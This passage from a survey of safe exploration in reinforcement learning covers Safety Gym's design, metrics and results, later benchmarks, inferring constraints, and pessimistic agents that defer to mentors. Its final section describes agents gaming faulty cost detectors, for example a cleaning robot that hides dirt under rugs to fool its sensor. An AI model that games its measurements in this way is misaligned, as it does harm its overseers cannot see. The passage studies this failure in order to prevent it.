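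These systems have a different aim from HIRL. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, concludes that the main problem in training robots with human help is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. A learned overseer that misses a stuck robot wastes some time, so it can be useful even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a Blocker. Its success therefore doesn't show that software can replace the person who prevents catastrophes.

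Fewer takeovers may not mean less work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that people may spend less time controlling a robot and more time labelling outcomes, auditing results and maintaining the software that checks it. Saunders and colleagues' formula omits some of this work, since it counts the hours spent labelling frames but not the time they spent watching videos of the failed Road Runner agent and correcting the Blocker's labels.

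## What did Safety Gym measure, and what did it show?

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on tasks of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provided an early shared test, a set of small grid environments for eight safety problems. In the safe exploration environment, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses 1 for every step. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends.

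At each step, the agent observes how many squares it is from the nearest water. The designers wanted it to keep this distance above zero even while learning, which amounts to a budget of zero for entering the water.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm had a way to obey a constraint, so both ignored the warning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested a simpler relative of Rainbow on the island, giving it a safety rating for each square and a penalty for falling in. This agent learned to avoid squares near the water and found the best route. But it had to learn what the rating meant from its rewards, so the rating couldn't reliably prevent the first falls.

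Leike and colleagues hoped that later researchers would build three-dimensional test worlds with realistic physics. They also warned that a test suite can reveal a safety problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

### Robots among hazards

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a benchmark of this more complex kind, in November 2019. Ray and colleagues presented it with a proposal to make constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration, without favouring any particular algorithm. They wanted designers to state safety requirements separately from the task and express them as limits, as safety engineers already do when they keep a system away from conditions that lead to harm. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead of a fixed penalty for each collision.

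Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal it travels to a series of marked positions, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a marked position. The robot receives a reward for finishing and small rewards for progress. According to *SPiDR* (2025), which rebuilt one of the Goal environments to run on graphics processors, the reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the goal, plus 1 on arrival. A robot that starts 2 units away therefore earns about 3 by any route. The only disadvantage of a detour around a hazard is that it takes time the robot could have used to reach more goals.

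There are five kinds of hazard:

- circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, although nothing physically stops it;
- vases, which are small blocks that represent fragile objects;
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles;
- buttons other than the one the robot should press;
- "gremlins", which are objects that move around and that the robot must not touch.

The robot detects its surroundings with simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances. It has separate readings for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to work out whether an object is a vase or a goal.

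Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. Another nine have no hazards, so researchers can check whether an agent can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a safe path.

At each step the cost is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Two violations at once, such as touching a vase while standing in a forbidden circle, still give a cost of 1. The easier Goal environments also contain a vase that the robot can hit with no cost.

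Safety Gym lets users choose the budget. Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode in their own experiments. Researchers still use these settings. For example, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same episode length, budget and 0-or-1 costs on ten newer tasks.

### Three metrics

Earlier papers had measured safety during training in different ways. Some compared cost curves by eye, and others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues proposed three metrics:

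1. The average return per episode.
2. The average cost per episode, which should be within the budget.
3. The cost rate, which is all the cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps.

An agent whose final policy exceeds the budget ranks below every agent whose final policy meets it. Between two agents that meet it after the same amount of training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

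Ray and colleagues expected the choice of cost rate to be controversial. They argued that it corresponds directly to safety, because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also includes unsafe steps within the budget, which a count of violations would leave out even though they are just as unsafe as steps over the budget. It is also easy to compare with the budget. For example, a run that averages 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of 0.025.

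"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges two weaknesses in the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. An agent that alternates between episodes with 0 and 50 unsafe steps has the same cost rate as one with 25 in every episode, although the second is more stable. The cost rate can also understate early harm in a long run. If an agent takes 100,000 unsafe steps at the start and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.01 after 10 million steps but only 0.001 after 100 million. I think total cost should appear beside the cost rate, since it can't fall as training continues.

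### Safe but unproductive

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). They compared these with Lagrangian versions of both, which adjust a penalty during training, and with CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, relative to PPO.

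| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

An agent's violation is its cost above the budget, divided by PPO's cost above the budget in the same environment. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode. If PPO averages 125 and an agent averages 35, PPO is 100 over budget and the agent is 10 over, so the agent's violation is 0.1. An agent below the budget scores 0, so staying well under budget in one environment can't offset a violation in another.

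The Lagrangian agents came close to meeting the budget but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO kept most of PPO's return but removed less than half of the excess cost, and it failed to fully satisfy the constraint in nearly every environment. In the 2017 experiments, CPO had controlled cost better than a Lagrangian method. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better". The surprise is credible because Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a joint lead author of the Safety Gym paper. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones.

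The experiments had limitations. Ray and colleagues used three random seeds per environment, tuned the algorithms by hand and ran CPO without the failure predictor that gave it a safety margin in 2017. The missing predictor probably explains little of the gap, since CPO nearly met its constraints without one in the 2017 comparison.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much random seeds and tuning affect results on a newer set of related tasks. The 95% confidence interval for a final score was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. In one pushing task, changing a single setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81. The cost of the Lagrangian methods stayed near the budget under most settings. If Safety Gym behaves similarly, its finding that Lagrangian methods control cost is more reliable than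 its figures for how much reward they lose.

An independent comparison also favoured Lagrangian methods. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, tried a range of settings for each algorithm in 16 environments and kept the best result that met the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian outperformed CPO and two other constrained methods in ten environments. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit in only three environments, and CPO usually lost by earning less reward rather than by exceeding the limit. With an ant robot on the Circle task, which Achiam and colleagues had used to demonstrate CPO, both algorithms met the limit, but TRPO-Lagrangian kept 74% of the unconstrained return and CPO 33%. CPO's large violations in Safety Gym may therefore come from those environments or from the tuning, but its lower ranking seems more robust.

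### A robot that wouldn't walk

Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian got 57% of PPO's return with Point, 37% with Car and 5% with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo rounded to zero. Unconstrained PPO learned to control Doggo's legs, and constrained agents could learn to avoid hazards with robots that were easy to move, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn walking and safety together. CPO got 55% of PPO's return with Doggo, but its violation was slightly worse than PPO's, even though PPO ignores cost.

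Ray and colleagues left this problem to future research. One possible explanation is that a robot that can barely walk gains little reward by moving but still incurs costs when it stumbles into hazards. A penalty could then teach it to keep still before it has learned to walk. The ants that never learned to earn any reward under a high fixed penalty in 2017 may have failed for the same reason.

The benchmark ranks an agent that meets the budget by doing nothing useful above a productive one that slightly exceeds it. This makes sense if the budget is the most harm anyone will accept. But low violation figures are impressive only alongside a good return, since a robot can avoid most hazards by staying still.

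### A quarter of a million unsafe steps

Ray and colleagues trained each Point and Car agent for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A run that averages exactly its budget therefore contains

10,000 × 25 = 250,000 unsafe steps.

For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, the figure is 2.5 million. Either run would satisfy the constraint on average throughout training.

One mistake can span many unsafe steps. A robot that spends 40 steps in a forbidden circle, for example, incurs a cost of 40. But even if every mistake lasted that long, the shorter run would contain 6,250 of them. Gronauer also found that no single group of settings worked well in every environment, so each task needed its own tuning. On a real robot, each trial run could do further harm, which the final run's cost rate would not include.

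OpenAI wanted algorithms that cause no harm even during training, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn not to crash without ever crashing. The algorithms it tested were far from this goal. Ray and colleagues explained that standard model-free algorithms that don't store past experience have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. The Atari agents that forgot about catastrophes once they stopped causing them are an example. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended research on agents that remember past experience or learn a model of their environment.

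### How it compares with the 2016 request

In 2016, Amodei, who later worked on Safety Gym, joined a call for environments with varied traps that a careful agent could predict and avoid. Safety Gym uses random layouts, which address the concern that agents would memorise the dangers of one simulator. Its hazards also differ in behaviour as well as appearance. For example, a gremlin, unlike a pillar, can run into a robot that is standing still.

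None of the hazards in Safety Gym is catastrophic. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, and the next one starts with a new layout, so no mistake has a lasting effect. In Leike and colleagues' island environment, by contrast, a single wrong step ends the episode. Safety Gym's hazards are also all physical, whereas the 2016 request included abstract ones.

The standard test also doesn't check whether an agent can anticipate an unfamiliar kind of danger. Each agent trains in one environment, where the kinds of hazard stay the same and only their positions change, so it can learn that vases are bad by hitting them. Ray and colleagues suggested two further tests that are closer to the original idea. Researchers could move a trained agent to an environment with different safety requirements and measure how quickly it adapts. They could also keep the requirements and change the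 task, to see whether the agent stops behaving safely while it learns the new one.

### Successors and critics

Other researchers soon built their own benchmarks. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare reinforcement learning with methods from control theory. It can therefore give an algorithm the equations that govern a robot's motion, and it can disturb the robot's controls and sensors in repeatable ways.

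Gronauer built Bullet-Safety-Gym mainly because most existing benchmarks, including Safety Gym, depended on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was then proprietary. He deliberately judged safety only at the end of training, ignoring earlier violations. This is reasonable for an agent that trains in simulation before moving to a real robot, but it doesn't measure whether the agent explores safely.

Tomilin and colleagues call *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous movements. It includes navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit.

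In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticised Safety Gym for offering too few kinds of robot, no complex interactions such as chasing, and unrealistic contact between objects. They added drones, robot arms and new tasks, and implemented eight algorithms on the same code base so that differences in programming wouldn't distort the comparison. Their complaint that Safety Gym has no "high-dimensional" robots is only partly fair, because Safety Gym's Doggo has 12 controls, while GUARD's four-legged ant has eight. Ray and colleagues had also designed Safety Gym so that users could add robots and hazards, and Zhao and colleagues built GUARD partly on its code.

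Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) wrote in *SafeDreamer* that when the budget is close to zero, existing Lagrangian methods often either break the constraint or meet it without completing the task. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent harm altogether, because success at a budget of 25 doesn't show that an algorithm could work at a budget of 0. Researchers can set a lower budget in Safety Gym, so the criticism applies more to the usual experiment than to the software.

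Speed is another limitation. Tomilin and colleagues estimated that running all their experiments would take almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium, compared with two weeks on CRAX, which runs its simulations on a graphics processor. Ray and colleagues had recognised in 2019 that the benchmark needed a lot of computing, and they recommended a subset of six environments for researchers with small budgets.

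Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds per environment and a cost budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in 96% of the 24 cases but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, a newer method that raises its penalty when the agent violates the constraint, did so in eight but met the budget in only 71%. Sauté, which had almost no constraint cost in its designers' Safety Gym experiment, met the budget in 25%. These figures are for final policies, so they don't measure how much harm each method did during training.

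### Recent scores

Huang and colleagues followed the route that Ray and colleagues had recommended, and their agent, SafeDreamer, learns a model that predicts rewards and costs. One version plans as follows:

1. It imagines many possible sequences of actions.
2. It keeps those with a predicted cost below the limit and looks among them for the highest reward. If too few qualify, it looks for the lowest cost instead.
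3. It refines the best candidates, takes one action and plans again.

They reported nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the agent's only input is camera images. But the agent learns its model from its own experience, so a low final cost doesn't mean it was safe from the start.

Two recent papers report scores on Safety Gym tasks or Safety-Gymnasium's versions of them. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes AS-SAC and VT-MPO, and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes ITES and compares it with SafeDreamer.

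| Task | Method | Return | Cost per episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | AS-SAC | 18.1 | 23.3 | 25 |
| PointGoal | VT-MPO | 17.7 | 30.3 | 25 |
| CarButton | AS-SAC | −1.6 | 4.0 | 25 |
| CarButton | VT-MPO | 0.8 | 58.8 | 25 |
| CarGoal1 | ITES | 18.3 | Below 40 | 40 |
| CarGoal1 | SafeDreamer | 6.6 | 0 | 40 |

The Goal tasks now seem manageable, although AS-SAC's average cost on PointGoal has a margin of error of 11.4, so its range extends well past the limit. CarButton remains hard. After 3 million training steps, one method was safe but had a negative return, while the other had a return near zero and more than twice the permitted cost.

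Which agent is better on CarGoal1 depends on the cost limit. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes SafeDreamer as suboptimal because it gives up reward to keep its cost far below 40. That is correct if 40 unsafe steps per episode are acceptable, but SafeDreamer would be the better agent if each of those steps injured someone.

Some researchers avoid exploration by training agents on recorded data. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares several such methods on Safety Gym's tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit appears to be 1. On the easier PointGoal task, its own method had a reward of 0.61 and a cost of 0.88. On the harder CarButton task, every method with a cost below 1 had a negative reward, and the method with the highest reward, 0.53, had a cost of 9.82. An agent trained this way does no harm while it learns, but collecting the data can involve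 unsafe steps.

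## What if nobody has written down the harm?

Safety Gym's designers deliberately left one vase out of the cost function in the easier Goal environments, so a robot that hits it in every episode has the same cost as one that never touches it. Outside a benchmark, designers may leave out a harm because nobody thought of it.

### What the cost function records

How much a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can do about a harm depends on what its cost function records. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot want it to stay a metre away from pedestrians, and they can calculate the cost of any position from a map. The robot only has to learn which actions bring it too close. A CMDP handles this case because a policy that meets the budget also limits the harm. A method that looks ahead can even rule out an untried action.

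Other harms can be detected only after they happen. The cost might be 1 whenever a parcel breaks, but the robot can't tell in advance which bumps break parcels. A limit on breakages still makes sense, but the robot has to break some parcels to find out which policies meet it. If a bump breaks one parcel in 100, a robot that has crossed it 100 times has a 37% chance of having seen no breakage, and it will then estimate the cost as zero. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard model-free methods that store no past experience also have to keep causing such harms. Storing experience can let the agent remember a harm without repeating it, but the agent still has to cause the harm once.

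The cost function may leave out some harms. Suppose the robot can cut through a park where birds nest on the ground, and the cost function doesn't count broken eggs. A policy's expected cost is then the same whether the robot crushes no eggs or a thousand. If eggs are the only thing at risk, every policy has zero cost and is feasible under any budget, even zero. With a positive budget, the Lagrange multiplier will fall to zero, and the agent will only maximise reward.

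Limiting one harm can also increase another that the cost function omits. Suppose the short route earns 10 at a recorded cost of 40, and the park route earns 9 at no recorded cost. Without a constraint, the robot always takes the short route. With an average cost budget of 25 per trip, it can take the short route on only 62.5% of trips, so it drives through the park on the other 37.5%.

Stricter constraints don't solve the problem of harms that nobody has written down. All seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare start from a given cost function or a given set of unsafe states.

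### Does a constraint only move the problem?

In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues answered a related criticism about alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. In reinforcement learning, this problem often takes the form of a reward function that looks correct but produces bad behaviour. Critics object that constrained reinforcement learning just moves the problem from the reward to the cost, since a designer who can write a faulty reward can also write a faulty cost.

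A hand-written specification can omit a penalty for some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage a harmful one. The 2016 argument against hard-coding, that designers can't anticipate every failure, applies to cost functions too. Some known harms are also hard to measure. Ray and colleagues wanted to prevent harms including injuries from robots and psychologically harmful recommendations. A contact sensor can count collisions, but there is no comparable sensor for psychological harm.

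They replied that any technique for learning a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function, as researchers later showed with language models. They also conjectured that "do not" rules would be easier than goals to learn and to transfer between tasks. An algorithm that exploits the structure of a problem usually needs fewer examples because it searches a narrower set of solutions. They thought separating "dos" from "don'ts" provides such structure.

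A cost function learned from people still misses any harm they don't recognise. Ray and colleagues didn't test their conjecture about "do not" rules, but experiments from the same period give it some support.

### Learning to predict a fall

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) observed that failures are often easy to recognise but hard to predict. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen over, but it is much harder to specify every movement that will make it fall. Their method is therefore given a signal that marks unsafe states, and learns which actions lead to them.

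A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure. Its score is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state, it is the discount factor γ times the expected score at the next step. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a fall certain three steps later scores 0.9³, or about 0.73, while one that makes a fall certain 20 steps later scores only 0.12. An agent that rejects actions scoring above 0.2 would avoid the nearer fall but not yet react to the more distant one.

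In the first phase of training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and the critic learns from those failures. In the second, the agent learns a new task while the critic screens its actions. If every action looks too risky, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on three simulated problems:

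- On a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot first learned to run at 0.3 metres per second, then at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time in the second phase, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often.
- A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, although the agent without the critic performed the task better.

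They also proved that every policy in the second phase stays within the chosen risk limit, given four assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, and its training data must cover everything the agent meets in the new task. A safe action must always be available. Finally, any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the limit. The experiments didn't rely on these assumptions. A 5% fall rate would be far too high for a robot that breaks when it falls.

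These results support the idea that a prohibition learned on one task can carry over to another. But the new tasks were close variants of the old ones, with the same robot and the same kind of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues also didn't compare the critic with a learned reward function, so the experiments don't show that prohibitions transfer better than goals. The critic also can't learn about a harm that the failure signal doesn't mark.

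### The same danger in a new place

An agent can fail to avoid a familiar danger when the layout changes. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 5 by 5 grids, each with one square of lava and one goal, then gave them a single attempt at each of a set of new grids. The rules, the physics and the appearance of lava stayed the same, but a standard agent trained on 1,000 grids still sometimes stepped into lava on the new ones.

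Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes significantly, and so did adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions. The classifier was like the Blocker in HIRL but was trained on the agent's own catastrophes in simulation. Because it learned only what to avoid, its success is modest evidence for separating "don'ts" from goals. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

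In CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin, groups of five agents did no better than a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the results differed from those on the grids because of timing. On the grids, lava is always one move away when the agent makes its mistake. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it can't change course in mid-air.

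They then tried using disagreement among the five agents as a signal to call for human help. After training on only ten levels, this disagreement helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, though such a short warning is of little use if the character has already jumped. Disagreement helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels.

### Learning from what people avoid

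People's behaviour can reveal prohibitions that nobody has written down. If commuters walk around the nests in the park instead of straight across them, an observer can guess that walking across them isn't allowed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gave a method for making this kind of guess by calculating which constraints make the observed behaviour most likely.

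Their method assumes that people choose a path with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's reward. Suppose there are only two paths, a direct one with a reward of −4 and a detour with a reward of −6. If both are allowed, people should choose the direct path about 7.4 times as often, and the chance that ten people independently all take the detour is about 6 in 10 billion. If the direct path is prohibited, that chance is 1, so a prohibition is a much better explanation for the ten detours.

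Given many observed paths, the algorithm considers only prohibitions that none of those paths violate. It adds the one that removes the most probability from paths people would otherwise take, and repeats this until another prohibition would barely improve the fit.

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm first used walks without the obstacle to learn people's ordinary preference for short paths. It then correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the floor, though it didn't mark every blocked square and wrongly marked three others.

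The method can only find prohibitions that people had some reason to break. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move was so unlikely to help anyone reach the goal that its absence was not evidence of a ban. Prohibitions inferred from one task may therefore leave out the ones that a robot has reason to break in a new task. For example, commuters who never need to enter the park reveal nothing about the nests, but a robot with a delivery on the far side may have a good reason to cross them.

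The algorithm also needs to know the reward, and every demonstration must respect the prohibition. Designers must also limit the candidate prohibitions, because otherwise the best-fitting answer forbids everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took this method as its starting point. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as assuming valid demonstrations and known rewards.

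### Why trying everything is dangerous

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter explain why an agent with no labels, demonstrations or simulator is likely to be destroyed or incapacitated if it tries to discover dangers through thorough exploration. They study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any environment they consider possible, their expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from their current situation. Such an agent has to keep trying everything to be sure it isn't missing something better.

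Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that the agent will eventually cause every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, though they note that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

The theorem relies on a "No Heaven Assumption", which excludes worlds where the agent can count on near-maximal reward forever and so doesn't need to explore further. According to the paper, the results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, so an agent that runs for a limited time may escape it.

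Even a wrecked agent that earns nothing whatever it does counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only with the best it can still do.

No agent can solve this problem alone. An agent might face two identical levers, one that would destroy it and one that is harmless and gives a high reward. It must either risk destruction by pulling one or earn nothing. Researchers usually judge learning algorithms by regret, the reward lost compared with a better policy. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that traps like this make general bounds on regret impossible. An adviser who knows the levers could tell the agent which one is safe.

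### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of failure without a description of them. It has a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world-model, which is a hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions.
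2. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction β of its total belief.
3. It works out each policy's worst expected reward under those models, and picks the policy whose worst case is best.
4. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

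Suppose an agent has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A shortcut is worth 0.9 under the most probable model, 0.8 under the next and 0 under the least probable. The usual route is worth 0.6 under all three. If β is 0.95, the agent ignores the least probable model and prefers the shortcut, whose worst case is 0.8. If β is 0.99, it considers all three and prefers the usual route.

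The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. For any such E, there is a model of the world that matches the real world until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can rule this model out. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, the worst case for causing E is zero reward, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

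If w is the probability that the agent initially gives to this imagined world, the theorem says that

Pr(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w.

The mentor may still cause E, but if people can trust the mentor not to, E will probably never happen. This applies to crushed eggs even if no designer has thought of eggs and nobody would notice the damage straight away. It also avoids a weakness of human intervention. An overseer may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

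Choosing β is difficult. If w is one in a million, the formula guarantees nothing at β = 0.95, and a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Designers who can't describe the harm can't calculate w either, so they can't know whether the agent is pessimistic enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for many steps first, which should raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

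The theorem also doesn't distinguish between good and bad new events. A sufficiently pessimistic delivery robot would let the mentor make the first trip to a new street, much as a strict rule about reversibility would stop the robot from handing over a parcel. And once an event has happened, the theorem no longer protects against it.

A pessimistic agent can still be useful. Cohen and Hutter proved that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if a mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time, at any level of pessimism β.

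These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, and that the rewards it receives never fall to zero. E must be simple enough for the agent's world-models to check whether it has happened. The performance results hold only in the limit and give no estimate of how long the agent will take. No computer could run the agent in full except with very simple models, so Cohen and Hutter offered it as inspiration for practical approximations.

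### How often must the agent ask?

A learner that relies on a mentor needs to ask often enough to stay safe but rarely enough to be useful, because answering takes human time, as labelling does in HIRL. Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent with an expert mentor in an environment that may contain traps. Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent must start with a finite set of models that includes the true one.

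In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut and colleagues score the learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. This is the product of its chances in each round, so small risks add up. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds would count as very safe under an average cost budget, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe.

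Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in general, any learner either keeps asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then gave an algorithm that does better under two assumptions. The learner must be able to apply what it knows about one situation to similar ones, and the mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods when mistakes aren't catastrophic. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help.

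In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to earning reward in any Markov decision process, including those with irreversible steps. Under similar assumptions, the agent's regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

These guarantees make an agent only as safe as its mentor. If a courier had crushed eggs in the park for years without noticing, a robot that learned from the courier would take the same path and have zero regret.

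## Will an agent work around its constraints?

A designer can identify the right harm but measure it badly. Suppose the delivery robot has a cost budget of 25 and can follow one of two policies. Policy A earns a reward of 6, and its true and measured costs are both 5. Policy B earns a reward of 9 and has a true cost of 100, but a faulty detector records only 10. Both policies appear to be within the budget, so the constrained optimum is B, which does four times as much harm as the designer allowed.

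Training compares policies by their reward and measured cost, and B is better on those figures. The robot can therefore learn B without knowing that the detector is faulty or even exists.

Lowering the budget helps little. If the designer cuts it to 9, the robot can still follow B on 80% of trips, with an average measured cost of 9 and an average true cost of 81. Only a budget of 5, the lowest that A can meet, rules out B entirely.

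Even rare detector errors matter, because the algorithm searches through so many policies. Suppose every policy that earns more than 8 exceeds the budget, and the detector wrongly passes one in 1,000 of them. A designer who tested the detector on a random sample would probably think it nearly perfect. But the constraint rules out the policies the detector catches, so if training ends with a policy that earns more than 8, it must be one the detector wrongly passed.

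### Dirt under the rug

Osei (2026) built a small example of this kind of failure in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot works on a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns the same score as removing it. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's readings, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 by putting down two rugs, and it delivered nothing to the bin.

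Osei then trained a second robot with a cost of 1 for each rug and a further 1 if the episode ended while it was still carrying dirt. These costs match the fault in the sensor exactly:

rise in sensor score = loads delivered + total cost.

If a hard limit keeps the total cost at or below K, deliveries can fall short of the sensor's figure by at most K. The experiment used a fixed penalty instead. The second robot put down no rugs and delivered two of the four loads, but it finished the episode holding a third load, the other trick the cost was supposed to prevent.

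This is modest evidence for constraints, because Osei knew both tricks when writing the cost function and tested the trained robots on only one layout. Half of each training batch for the second robot also came from demonstrations of cleaning without the tricks. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the robot began returning to its old behaviour, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

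A faulty detector can also arise inside the learning algorithm. Many constrained methods train a neural network to predict future cost, and when the agent is over budget they favour the actions with the lowest predictions. This tends to select actions whose cost is underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The lower prediction will be 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9.

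Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. In a range of environments, each network's predictions were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Dangerous states therefore looked safe, and agents entered them for the reward. Their own method keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds a cost when the agent approaches similar ones. They reported significantly fewer violations with comparable reward. But the memory stores only states where the environment recorded a cost, so it can't correct for harm that the original detector missed.

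Some measurement errors make a system too cautious instead. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. Errors in its distance measurements made it overly cautious. The planner repeatedly violated the constraints when the distances were exact but its model of its own motion had an 80% error in speed. The comparison used five random seeds. Because the planner doesn't learn from reward, the results don't show which errors an agent would learn to exploit.

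### Filters outside the agent

A cost budget is part of the agent's objective because the learning algorithm uses measured cost to choose between policies. A filter sits outside the agent and changes its actions before they reach the environment. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and the Blocker in HIRL are both filters, but HIRL also penalised blocked actions, which put part of the constraint into the reward.

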